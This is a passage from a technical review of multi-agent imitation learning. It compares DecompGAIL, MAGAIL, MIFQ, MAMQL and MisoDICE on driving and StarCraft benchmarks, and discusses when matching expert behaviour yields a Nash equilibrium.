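In the crash example, suppose the well-driven car gives each neighbour a weight of 0.5, while the crashing cars give each other a weight of 1. If every score is 0.5 before the crash, the well-driven car's reward is 0.69 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.39. The crash changes none of its scores, so its reward stays at 1.39. If the crashing cars' shared score drops to 0.01, each one's reward falls from 1.73 to 1.05. An undivided discriminator that gave the whole scene 0.01 would have cut the well-driven car's reward from 0.69 to 0.01.

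Training then adds a share of the neighbours' rewards to the car's own:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + the sum over neighbours j of λᵢⱼ rⱼ

The weight λᵢⱼ also shrinks with distance. Guo and colleagues include the weighted term because cars that improve only their own scores can make the traffic around them less realistic. But the term brings back some of the noise that the decomposition removed. With λ = 0.5 for both neighbours, the crash lowers the good driver's total from 3.12 to 2.44, a fall of 22 per cent. A driver sometimes deserves the lower score, since a car that swerves may cause a crash between two others, and the pairwise scores alone could miss its role.

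The formula also gives a car more reward in a crowd when all the scores are 0.5, because every neighbour adds a positive amount and close neighbours add more. The discriminator should counteract this once cars drive closer together than humans do. The benchmark's interaction scores improved, which suggests that any crowding was mild.

### Does the decomposition make training steadier?

To test the diagnosis, Guo and colleagues trained PS-GAIL with each car's 5 nearest neighbours, its 10 nearest, and all those within 60 metres. They compared these runs with DecompGAIL using all neighbours within 60 metres. As the number of neighbours rose, PS-GAIL's discriminator scores fell on average and varied more, and its traffic became less realistic. DecompGAIL's scores stayed near 0.5 with little variation, and its realism improved steadily.

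The discriminator scores alone would be weak evidence, because giving a discriminator less information also keeps its scores closer to 0.5. The rise in realism is stronger evidence, because the benchmark measures realism independently of the discriminator.

The table shows how different forms of adversarial fine-tuning changed a policy's results on 880 validation scenes. Every run started from the same kind of cloned policy. "R1" is a gradient penalty on the recorded data, one of the simple penalties that Mescheder and colleagues showed to help GANs converge.

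| Training | Realism | Collision likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.9667 |
| PS-GAIL | 0.7674 | 0.9494 |
| PS-GAIL with R1 penalty | 0.7776 | 0.9704 |
| DecompGAIL without the map score | 0.7801 | 0.9794 |
| DecompGAIL without the neighbour scores | 0.7772 | 0.9573 |
| DecompGAIL, neighbours averaged equally | 0.7819 | 0.9635 |
| DecompGAIL without the neighbours' rewards | 0.7871 | 0.9788 |
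| DecompGAIL | 0.7889 | 0.9837 |

PS-GAIL made the cloned policy worse. Gradient penalties undid part of the damage, but even with the best of the three, the policy remained worse than it was before PS-GAIL. The same penalties slightly harmed DecompGAIL. Guo and colleagues think this is because a collision is a sudden event, and a discriminator whose output changes only gradually can't distinguish a near miss from a crash. They fixed the penalty's weight at 1, so tuning it might have helped more.

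The distance weights seem to matter as much as the decomposition. When every neighbour counted equally, DecompGAIL also finished below the cloned policy. The later version of the paper sets α to 10 and β to 2.5 for the neighbour scores. If distances are in metres, a neighbour 5 metres away has a weight of 1.35 and one 20 metres away a weight of 0.003. DecompGAIL includes every car within 60 metres, but its reward depends almost entirely on the closest few, which probably explains part of its stability.

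Fine-tuning seems to have about halved collisions, although the gain of 0.0053 over the cloned policy is small. Recorded cars almost never collide, so one minus the collision likelihood is roughly the share of simulated cars that collide. That share fell from about 3.3% to 1.6%. The paper doesn't report how much any of these scores varied across training runs.

### First place by 0.0006

On the 2025 benchmark's test scenes, DecompGAIL had the highest realism score of the methods that Guo and colleagues compared. Most of its rivals build on the same base model, SMART, which clones human driving by predicting each road user's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model predicts the next word. The methods differ in how they improve on it:

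- Closed-loop supervised fine-tuning runs the policy in simulation. At each step it takes several of the policy's most likely movements and picks the one that ends nearest to the recorded position. The policy then learns how to continue from states slightly off the recording.
- SMART-R1 adds reinforcement learning, with a recipe modelled on the one behind the language model DeepSeek-R1.
- RLFTSim also uses reinforcement learning. As *RLFTSim* (2026) explains, its reward comes from the benchmark's own realism score.
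- TrajTok improves the vocabulary of movements and the training labels, and still learns by cloning alone.

| Method | Realism | Interaction | minADE (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.8152 | 1.42 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.8110 | 1.29 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.8129 | 1.33 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.8116 | 1.32 |
| Closed-loop supervised fine-tuning | 0.7846 | 0.8106 | 1.31 |
| SMART, cloning only | 0.7814 | 0.8089 | 1.39 |

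DecompGAIL leads SMART-R1 by 0.0006 and closed-loop supervised fine-tuning by 0.0018. Each score comes from one submitted model, so the table doesn't show how much a second training run would change the order. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (July 2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855 on the same leaderboard, which differs from the score used here by half of DecompGAIL's lead. The five improved methods are best treated as tied. TrajTok's score especially weakens the case for adversarial training, because it came within 0.0012 of the top without any training by interaction.

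DecompGAIL's tie with RLFTSim is a respectable result for a discriminator, because RLFTSim trained directly on the benchmark's measure of realism, while DecompGAIL had to learn its reward from the recordings. A learned reward could be useful where no one has written a good measure of realism. DecompGAIL's clearest lead is in interaction, the part of driving that its pairwise scores target.

It had the worst minADE in the table. This measure is the average distance between the recorded positions and those in the closest of the 32 simulated futures, and it doesn't count towards the realism score. Guo and colleagues attribute the result to their objective, which matches distributions of behaviour and doesn't reward closeness to any particular trajectory. That is plausible, but a loss of variety would have the same effect, because 32 similar futures are less likely to include one near what the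 driver actually did. Fine-tuning raised minADE from 1.39 to 1.42 metres, so a mild form of mode collapse remains possible.

The result is also little evidence of how well adversarial imitation works from scratch, because DecompGAIL is best understood as a short correction to a policy that already drives well. The policy was trained with 32 epochs of cloning, which took about 44 hours on eight processors, and then 2 adversarial epochs, which took about 10 hours. The later version by Guo and colleagues, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, also keeps a cloning term in the adversarial objective, which holds the policy close to the human data.

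### The same network with different training

Leaderboards compare whole systems, which differ in many ways at once. In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2025) varied the training method and kept almost everything else fixed. They used drone recordings of entries and exits on German motorways, with about 26 controlled cars per scene, and ran each method with five random seeds.

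Their simulator is differentiable, meaning it can calculate how a small change in one action would alter every later position. The closed-loop supervised method uses these calculations to reduce the squared distance between simulated and recorded positions over a ten-second run. The adversarial method uses them to pass the discriminator's gradient directly to the policy, which avoids the noisy trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the table, collisions are the percentage of cars that crash during a run, off-road driving is the percentage of time spent off the road, and displacement is the average distance from the recording over five seconds.

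| Training | Collisions | Off-road | Displacement (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 2.67 | 6.42 | 2.22 |
| Adversarial, with a cloning term | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.95 |
| Closed-loop supervised | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.25 |
| Closed-loop supervised, with collision penalty | 0.39 | 2.52 | 3.57 |
| Adversarial and closed-loop supervised | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial and closed-loop supervised, with collision penalty | 0.17 | 2.28 | 1.47 |

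The adversarial method improved on cloning here, whereas PS-GAIL made the SMART policy worse. One likely reason is that Bitzer and colleagues' cloned policy drove badly, which left more room for improvement. The supervised method did much better than the adversarial one, with less than a third of the collisions. It also matched the human distributions of speed and acceleration more closely. Its displacement was low too, as expected for a method trained to reduce displacement.

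Combining supervised and adversarial training worked best. Adding the discriminator to supervised training cut displacement from 1.25 to 0.93 metres, a difference well beyond the spread across seeds. The improvements in collisions and off-road driving were smaller than the spread or close to it. Bitzer and colleagues suggest that the supervised signal steadies the adversarial training. They also warn that the comparison depends on how well they tuned the adversarial method, and that motorway drivers may have few distinct manoeuvres to choose from. A deterministic policy trained on squared distance would have more trouble at a junction where drivers might turn either way.

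The effect of the collision penalty supports the worry about RAIL. The penalty reduced crashes, but the cars left the road several times as often, presumably to avoid one another. RAIL also penalised leaving the road, which would prevent this, but each new penalty requires another guess about what human drivers care about.

Bitzer and colleagues also retested PS-GAIL's main idea, training all the cars together, by training some policies to control one car among replayed ones and then letting them control every car. With closed-loop supervised training, these policies had a collision rate of 0.63 per cent and an off-road rate of 1.46 per cent, compared with 0.51 and 0.68 per cent after training with all the cars. Training together had a modest benefit for most of the methods. The main exception was an adversarial policy that chose its actions from a Gaussian mixture. It crashed less often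 after training among replayed cars (1.88 per cent against 2.87), though its results after training with all the cars varied widely from seed to seed.

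## Do methods without a discriminator do better?

In the motorway comparison, supervised training in a simulator beat adversarial training, which raises the question of whether multi-agent imitation needs a discriminator. The main alternative also tries to match the experts' behaviour, but it learns a single function that represents both the policy and the reward instead of training two networks against each other. Its multi-agent versions have beaten MAGAIL and MA-AIRL, sometimes by a wide margin, but nearly all of the evidence comes from the people who developed these methods.

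### One function for policy and reward

A soft Q-function, Q(s, a), estimates the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, plus a bonus for the randomness of later actions. The corresponding value of a state is

V(s) = log of the sum over a of exp(Q(s, a))

Both the policy and the reward follow from Q:

- π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))
- r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × the expected value of V(s′)

Inverse reinforcement learning normally has two unknowns that pull in opposite directions. The reward should favour the experts over the learner, and the learner should do as well as it can under that reward. IQ-Learn, a single-agent method from 2021, removes one of them. For any given Q, the learner's best policy is the formula above, so nothing has to search for it. Substituting it leaves

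maximise over Q: E_expert[Q(s, a) − γV(s′)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where s₀ is the starting state. The first term is the experts' average reward, and the second is the most the learner could get, including the randomness bonus. With the sign reversed, this is a single minimisation. It has no second player, so the kind of circling that afflicted the speeding driver doesn't arise.

The objective is closer to behavioural cloning than it looks. Along the experts' trajectories, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], because successive terms cancel. Substituting this gives

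E_expert[Q(s, a) − V(s)] = E_expert[log π(a|s)]

This is BC's log loss with the sign reversed. The difference between the two methods is a penalty that keeps the rewards bounded. A common penalty replaces each expert reward r with r − r²/2, which is largest at r = 1. With the penalty, the objective is again a smooth distance between occupancy measures, as in GAIL, minus an entropy bonus.

The driver who brakes at an amber light nine times in ten shows the penalty's effect. In a single decision without the penalty, the learner also brakes 90 per cent of the time. Its Q-values for braking and accelerating differ by 2.20, the same preference that AIRL's f retains. With the penalty and an entropy weight of 1, it brakes only 78 per cent of the time. A smaller entropy weight would reduce the error. The reward also remains ambiguous. Without the penalty, adding the same amount to both Q-values changes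 neither the objective nor the policy.

### Mixing the agents' functions: MIFQ

With several agents, the sum inside V covers every combination of actions. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations. Training each agent separately avoids this sum, but each agent then learns without taking the others into account. *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a compromise for cooperative tasks, called multi-agent inverse factorised Q-learning (MIFQ).

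Each agent i has its own soft Q-function Qᵢ, based on its own observations, and computes Vᵢ and its policy from that. During training, two mixing networks, M_Q and M_V, combine the agents' values:

Q_total = −M_Q(−Q₁, …, −Qₙ)

V_total = M_V(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The totals then replace Q and V in the objective. Other networks set the mixing weights from the global state, which the agents don't need after training. The mixing has to be nonlinear to achieve much. An earlier preprint, *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, proves that if the mixing networks only compute a weighted sum, training them is equivalent to training each agent alone.

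MIFQ's loss is convex in the Q-values if the mixing networks have non-negative weights and convex activation functions. Such a network is convex and never decreases when an input rises, so V_total is convex because each Vᵢ is a convex function of the Q-values. The two minus signs make Q_total concave. The objective adds Q_total and subtracts V_total, so it is concave, and the loss, which is its negative, is convex.

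This guarantee applies only when the Q-values are free variables and the mixing weights are fixed, whereas real training adjusts the parameters of all the networks at once. As printed, the objective has no maximum when the mixing networks are also trained, because lowering V_total by 1 everywhere and Q_total by γ leaves every implied reward unchanged but raises the objective by 1 − γ. This drift need not harm the policies, which depend only on the agents' own Q-functions, but it shows how little the theorem establishes about the full training problem.

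In an appendix, Bui and colleagues also warn that the result fails if the agents share a network, as they do in the implementation. The warning is probably left over from the preprint, where it follows a different result with the same number. A concave objective stays concave when the agents are required to have equal Q-functions.

Convex activations helped in practice. When Bui and colleagues replaced MIFQ's convex activations with either of two non-convex ones, its win rate fell on all nine of the StarCraft and Gold Miner tasks described below. But both replacements also flatten out for large inputs, which could have caused part of the drop.

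The single minimisation requires summing over actions, which is impossible for continuous actions such as steering angles. For these, the preprint trains separate policy networks to approximate the missing formula, and alternates between improving the policies and improving Q. This is again a max-min problem, although neither side is a classifier. The published paper leaves this version out.

### How MIFQ compared with MAGAIL

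The main test was SMACv2, a set of combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, whose three factions are Protoss, Terran and Zerg. Each agent controls one unit with a limited view, and the team fights the game's built-in opponent. Starting positions and unit types vary between battles. In Gold Miner, two agents compete for gold against two programmed opponents. The table shows percentage win rates with 4,096 demonstrations, averaged over four random seeds.

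| Task | Expert | BC | Separate IQ-Learn | MASQIL | MA-AIRL | MAGAIL | MIFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 v 5 | 86.7 | 19.5 | 33.6 | 47.7 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 72.7 |
| Protoss, 10 v 10 | 90.3 | 5.5 | 16.6 | 36.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 | 77.3 |
| Terran, 5 v 5 | 81.7 | 18.0 | 19.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 71.9 |
| Terran, 10 v 10 | 81.7 | 6.2 | 14.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 72.7 |
| Zerg, 5 v 5 | 73.5 | 10.9 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 18.8 | 60.9 |
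| Zerg, 10 v 10 | 76.3 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 31.2 | 59.4 |
| Gold Miner, easy | 82.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 | 36.7 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 60.2 |
| Gold Miner, medium | 74.9 | 28.1 | 9.8 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 49.2 |
| Gold Miner, hard | 69.8 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 20.9 | 39.8 |

MIFQ beat the other methods by a wide margin in every row, but stayed well below the expert. Its lead is larger than in the preprint, where it won 63 per cent of the Protoss 5 v 5 battles and 54 per cent of the Terran 10 v 10 ones. The published paper also tests a version that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. That version scores 64.8 and 53.8, close to the preprint's results. Sampling actions from the policy accounts for the rest of the difference.

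Removing the discriminator did not by itself improve on MAGAIL. Separate IQ-Learn has no discriminator, yet MAGAIL beat it on seven of the nine tasks. MASQIL, which also has none, runs ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for expert steps and 0 for the learners' own, and it performed about as well as MAGAIL. MIFQ's advantage therefore seems to come from combining inverse soft Q-learning with a good way of mixing the agents' values.

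The results of another baseline, SAC-IQ, make it doubtful that the single minimisation was essential. SAC-IQ combines IQ-Learn with an actor-critic method and one centralised Q-function. On the six StarCraft tasks it won 57.5 per cent of battles on average, compared with 69.2 per cent for MIFQ and 22.1 per cent for MAGAIL. On Gold Miner, however, it did no better than MAGAIL.

Bui and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. With only 128, MIFQ had an average win rate of 32 per cent on the six StarCraft tasks, while MAGAIL scored zero on five of them. This is good evidence that MIFQ needs less data in these conditions. But MAGAIL did better on five of the six tasks with 2,048 demonstrations than with the 4,096 used in the main table, averaging 34 per cent against 22. Doubling the data shouldn't make a well-tuned method so much worse. With 2,048 demonstrations, MAGAIL won 46.9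 per cent of the Zerg 10 v 10 battles and MIFQ won 53.9 per cent, a gap smaller than MIFQ's spread of 11.8.

Some of the other baseline results look odd too. BC averaged 9 per cent with 128 demonstrations and only 12 per cent with 4,096, so something other than the amount of data is probably limiting it, such as the network or the length of training. MAGAIL and MA-AIRL also have the same Terran 5 v 5 result, including the spread (10.9 ± 4.5), which may be a copying error.

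On the particle tasks, MIFQ had no general advantage. The table gives rewards with 128 demonstrations, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Expert | BC | MASQIL | MA-AIRL | MAGAIL | MIFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent knows the other's target | −17.3 | −18.3 | −36.6 | −40.7 | −40.0 | −20.5 |
| Navigation | −11.1 | −20.5 | −23.0 | −26.5 | −24.3 | −24.2 |
| Speaker and listener | −19.4 | −27.5 | −104.3 | −125.5 | −78.7 | −26.3 |

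BC was the best imitator on the first two tasks, and MAGAIL matched MIFQ in navigation. The last row is harder to explain.

### Why did MAGAIL fail with a speaker and a listener?

The speaker-and-listener task is the cooperative communication task on which MAGAIL came close to the expert in the original papers. In the preprint on MIFQ, MAGAIL scored −136.5 and behavioral cloning (BC) scored −28.6. The published paper reports a higher MAGAIL score of −78.7, which is still far below BC.

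Jeon and colleagues provide a useful third set of results from their own implementation of MAGAIL.

| | Yu and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues | Bui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policies | Cloned | Random | Not stated |
| Demonstrations | 200 | 100 | 128 |
| Policy optimiser | MACK | Their own version of MACK | Not stated |
| Training steps | Not stated | Up to 1.25 million | 100,000 |
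| MAGAIL's score | −12.8 | −15.0 | −78.7 |

The amount of data can't explain the conflict, because Jeon and colleagues used the least. Extra data also didn't consistently help in the experiments by Bui and colleagues. MAGAIL scored −92.5 with 4 demonstrations, −134.8 with 32 and −78.7 with 128.

The environments differ somewhat. The expert scored −12.7 in the experiments by Yu and colleagues and −19.4 in those by Bui and colleagues, so the rewards, episodes or experts differed. But this difference of about 7 is small compared with MAGAIL's drop of 66, and BC performed well in the newer version.

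Pretraining probably accounts for part of the conflict. If Bui and colleagues had also started MAGAIL from cloned policies, it would have begun at about −27.5, and training would have had to undo most of what the policies had learned. More likely, they started it from scratch. That can't fully explain the conflict, though, because Jeon and colleagues also started from scratch and MAGAIL still learned the task.

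The most likely remaining explanations are the training budget and the tuning. If MAGAIL used batches of 1,000 steps, as in most of the original experiments, 100,000 steps gave it only 100 rounds of updates. MIFQ stores and reuses its experience, so a short run is less of a disadvantage for it. Bui and colleagues list a single learning rate for the particle tasks, 0.00002. If MAGAIL's discriminator used it too, that rate was 500 times lower than the 0.01 that Jeon and colleagues used, although rates for different optimisers aren't strictly comparable.

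Training also seems to have got stuck. With 16 demonstrations, MAGAIL and MA-AIRL both scored exactly −134.0 with no spread across seeds, and MA-AIRL had the same score with 4 and with 8. Different methods and seeds rarely get identical scores unless the agents have all settled into the same fixed behaviour. MASQIL also did badly, at −104.3, and it has no discriminator that could explain the low score.

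So the low score is fair evidence that MAGAIL learns slowly from a cold start, at least with these settings, but it doesn't show that a discriminator is unsuited to the task. The same doubt applies to the StarCraft results, where every method had a million steps and nobody has published an independent run of MAGAIL for comparison.

### Averaging over the other agents: MAMQL

MIFQ assumes that the agents share one reward. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, wanted a method for agents whose interests partly conflict. Theirs, called multi-agent marginal Q-learning from demonstrations (MAMQL), gives each agent a Q-function that averages over what the others might do:

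Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = the average of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) when the other agents follow their current policies

If the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces a single-agent problem with Q̄ᵢ as its soft Q-function, so IQ-Learn's objective applies directly. MAMQL therefore assumes that the experts play a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). This equilibrium suits experts who act simultaneously better than MA-AIRL's does.

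Non-stationarity remains, because the average changes whenever a partner learns. The calculation is also approximate, because Haynam and colleagues use the one recorded next state instead of averaging over all possible next states. An exact average would require trying every combination of the other agents' actions, which means 27 combinations for one car among four with three actions each. They acknowledge that their estimate is biased, but expect it to be acceptable once the learners behave much like the experts.

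As with any QRE, the averaged rewards don't uniquely determine the full rewards. MAMQL trains a second network to estimate the full rewards. When averaged, these estimates must match the rewards implied by Q̄ᵢ, and a regulariser selects among the estimates that meet this condition.

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three tasks with artificial experts:

- In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for a reward of 1 each. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but both agents have to be standing on one at the same moment.
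- In Overcooked, two cooks prepare onion soup together, and each gets 10 for every delivery.
- In Highway, four cars cross an intersection. Each gets 2 for arriving and loses 4 in a collision.

| Method | Gems, per agent | Overcooked | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| BC | 4.45 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Separate IQ-Learn | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
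| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL matched the expert on Highway and came close on Gems, but earned only about half of the expert's reward in Overcooked. On all three tasks, it did better than a version of IQ-Learn that was given every agent's actions. The two methods are similar apart from MAMQL's averaging, which suggests that the averaging helps.

The comparison with MA-AIRL is weaker. MA-AIRL did worse than cloning on Gems and Highway, even though the original version starts from cloned policies. It is listed as converging after exactly 100,000 episodes on every task, against 4,000 to 13,000 for MAMQL, which looks more like a limit on training than a measurement. Each score is an average over 1,000 test episodes, but Haynam and colleagues give no error bars and don't say how many times they trained each method. They did not test MAGAIL.

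They also report that MAMQL's inferred rewards had a squared error 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. Squared error is a harsh measure here because even harmless shaping counts as error.

### Learning from recordings alone

MIFQ and MAMQL still need an environment to train in, unlike offline methods. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the recordings are unlabelled and most are bad. Its StarCraft datasets mixed 200 expert trajectories with 1,000 poor ones.

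MisoDICE first has a language model, GPT-4o, judge which of two trajectories is better, for many pairs. A second model learns a reward from these judgements and ranks all the trajectories, and the best ones become the expert set. The method then trains a classifier to distinguish the expert set from the whole collection, and uses its output to estimate how over-represented each joint action is among the experts. Finally, it clones the recorded actions with different weights. Ignoring later consequences, the weight is proportional to

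(frequency among experts / frequency in the whole collection)^(1/(1 + α))

where α sets how closely the learner should also stay to the whole collection. If only the experts take some action, its frequency ratio is 6, because they supply a sixth of the data. With α = 0, that action gets six times the weight of one that is equally common in good and bad play. With α = 1, it gets about 2.4 times the weight. Actions found only in bad trajectories get none. The full method also takes account of where each action leads, through a value function that it learns by convex optimisation.

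MisoDICE thus contains a classifier of the same kind as GAIL's, but the classifier trains once, on fixed data, and no learner changes its behaviour in response. The instability of adversarial training comes from the feedback between classifier and learner, so "without a discriminator" is a slightly misleading name for what these alternatives have in common.

MisoDICE had the highest average return on 18 of 19 StarCraft maps and tied on the other. It beat the best of three versions of BC by 6 to 35 per cent. The baselines did not include MAGAIL, MA-AIRL or MIFQ, so the results are not direct evidence about adversarial training. Like BC, MisoDICE is exposed to covariate shift.

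Some methods from 2026 instead require more than recordings. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) develop an interactive method and report that it clearly outperforms BC on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4. They also prove that when transitions and rewards are linear in a set of known features, the amount of data a related algorithm needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cooperative agents that start from cloned policies and then improve by reinforcement learning. Because they had a reward to learn from, these agents could aim to exceed the demonstrator, which pure imitation doesn't, and they did so on two of four tasks.

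### Who ran the comparisons, and what each method needs

Almost every comparison with MAGAIL or MA-AIRL so far comes from researchers proposing a rival method, which they know best and have more reason to tune. Haynam and colleagues say they tuned the available settings comprehensively, but not how much of that effort went into MA-AIRL. Bui and colleagues say they chose settings for each environment to make all the algorithms stable, and they list one set per environment.

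Researchers who propose a rival method don't always report a weak baseline. Jeon and colleagues' MAGAIL baseline beat their own method on the communication task with 100 demonstrations. Such results deserve extra weight because they go against the interests of the people reporting them. Comparisons between two versions of a researcher's own method are also more trustworthy than comparisons with someone else's, so the evidence for good mixing in MIFQ and for averaging in MAMQL is stronger than the evidence that either method beats a well-tuned discriminator.

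The methods also differ in what they require, which the scores hide.

| Method | Practice in an environment | Data used in the tests | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | None | Expert recordings | None |
| MAGAIL and MA-AIRL | Yes, with fresh experience every round | 100 to 400 recordings in the original tests | Discriminators and critics |
| MIFQ | Yes, with stored experience | Up to 128 recordings on particle tasks and 4,096 on the others | Discrete actions, a shared reward, and the global state during training |
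| MAMQL | Yes, with stored experience | Up to 70,000 steps or episodes | Discrete actions |
| MisoDICE | None | 1,200 recordings of mixed quality | A way to judge which recordings are better |

It is unclear whether MAMQL's dataset sizes are in steps or episodes, because Haynam and colleagues use both units for the same datasets. MAMQL's objective also allows training from recorded demonstrations alone, but they found that letting the agents practice in the environment worked better.

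The methods' computing requirements are difficult to compare because neither paper gives running times for individual methods. Bui and colleagues used four machines, each with a 48-gigabyte graphics processor, and cut MIFQ's store of experience to 5,000 entries on the harder tasks to save memory. Haynam and colleagues used eight large processors, but say that a single consumer card with 6 gigabytes is enough to train MAMQL.

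MIFQ is the better-supported choice for a cooperative task with discrete actions and a simulator, especially when demonstrations are scarce. Its advantage is much less certain for robots and cars with continuous controls, because its training becomes a max-min problem again and the published paper reports no results on such tasks.

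## Does matching the experts produce an equilibrium?

Better tuning or more data can bring any of these methods closer to the experts' recorded behaviour, but even an exact match doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. With an exact match, the occupancy measures are the same, so each agent earns what its expert earned, whatever the true rewards are. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Whether an agent can gain depends on how the others would respond in the situations the change creates. Demonstrations often omit those responses, because experts don't make moves that the others would punish.

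### Value gap, Nash gap and regret gap

Write E for the experts' policies and π for the learners'. The value gap measures how much worse an agent does under the learned policies than under the experts':

value gap = the largest over i of [Vᵢ(E) − Vᵢ(π)]

The Nash gap measures how much one agent could gain by deviating while the other learners stay as they are:

Nash gap = the largest over i and πᵢ′ of [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π)]

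Neither gap determines the other. On the narrow road, let the experts both keep left and earn 2 each.

| Learners | Each earns | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep left | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| One keeps left, the other right | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Learners who both keep right have copied the experts badly but are still in equilibrium.

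The regret gap allows for experts who are not in equilibrium. It is the most that any learner could gain by deviating, minus the most that any expert could have gained by deviating. If the experts tossed coins and the learners copied them exactly, the Nash gap would be 0.25 and the regret gap would be zero. When the experts are in equilibrium, the two gaps are equal.

Tang and colleagues define regret for a mediator, such as a routing app that privately recommends an action to each driver. The mediator draws all the recommendations from one joint policy, so it can coordinate the agents' actions. Regret is the most any agent could gain by disregarding its recommendations. With a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal, because the best deviation from either the expert's or the learner's policy is the optimal policy.

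With several agents the two come apart, and a simple identity shows where. For any deviation πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) = [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ′, E₋ᵢ)] + [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, E₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(E)] + [Vᵢ(E) − Vᵢ(π)]

Exact matching makes the last bracket zero. The middle bracket is what agent i would gain by deviating among experts, which is never positive if the experts are at an equilibrium. Only the first bracket can then make deviating profitable. It is the difference between agent i's return from deviating among learners and its return from deviating among experts, and the demonstrations may contain no information about either.

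### A perfect copy that is not an equilibrium

Tang and colleagues' game lasts T steps and has two agents with the same reward. The experts both choose action 1 in the starting state, which leads to a path with no reward. If agent 1 chooses action 2 instead, the pair arrives in a side state. Agent 2's expert would choose action 3 there, and agent 1 would gain nothing by deviating. But if agent 2 chooses action 1 while agent 1 again chooses action 2, the pair moves to a path with a reward of 1 at every step.

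The learners copy the experts in every state the experts visit, but learner 2 chooses action 1 in the side state. Players enter the side state only if somebody deviates, so the learners' occupancy measure equals the experts' and the value gap is zero under every reward function. Yet learner 1 could gain T − 2 (98 when T is 100) by deviating in two states. The experts could gain nothing by deviating, so the regret gap is also 98. Bergerault and colleagues adapted the game to discounted rewards, where the Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ) − 1, or 9 at a discount factor of 0.9.

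The same could happen in traffic. Suppose expert drivers close the gap whenever another car tries to push in, so nobody pushes in and the recordings show only orderly queues. A learner could reproduce the queues perfectly and still brake for any car that pushed in, so other drivers would gain by pushing in.

Neither recording more queues nor using a discriminator would help. If MAGAIL's learners reach an unrecorded situation during training, the experts' frequency p is zero for every action there, so GAIL's immediate reward, log(1 + p/q), is zero whatever the learner does. Later rewards may still favour actions that lead back to familiar states, but those actions need not include the experts' response.

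Tang and colleagues' game proves that a perfect copy of the experts can fail to be an equilibrium. The agents in it share a reward, so the deviation would benefit both. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain from deviating would be the other's loss.

### What the demonstrations have to cover

Bergerault and colleagues show that if the experts are in a Nash equilibrium and visit every state with nonzero probability, exactly matching their state-action occupancy measure reproduces their policies in every state, so the Nash gap is zero. Noisy experts, such as those in a quantal response equilibrium, come close to meeting this coverage condition because they take every action with some probability. They can still visit some states very rarely. If reaching a state takes three consecutive mistakes, each with probability 0.01, the experts reach it once in a million attempts on average.

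Matching the states alone is not enough, even with full coverage. In Bergerault and colleagues' example, two agents with a shared reward move among three states. The experts always choose the same action as each other and earn 2/3 per step on average. The learners always choose different actions and earn −1 per step, but both pairs visit the three states equally often. Learner 2 could restore the experts' behaviour by switching its own action, so the Nash gap is at least

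(2/3 + 1)/(1 − γ) = (5/3)/(1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.9 this is 16.7, and the largest gap possible with rewards between −1 and 1 is 20.

This failure is easier to notice than the one in the side state, because the value gap is also 16.7 and the agents visibly do badly. It is also easier to avoid, because the discriminators in MAGAIL and MA-AIRL receive actions as well as states, and an exact match on both would rule it out. Methods that compare only the states agents visit can still fail this way.

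### Small errors and dominant strategies

Real training never matches the experts exactly, and a small mismatch does not guarantee a small Nash gap. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, for a known game and a given amount of mismatch, computing the smallest Nash gap any such learners could have is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which researchers believe has no efficient general algorithm. This does not make it hard to measure the gap of one particular set of policies, because when the rewards and dynamics are known, fixing all the agents but one leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. In imitation learning, however, the rewards are usually unknown.

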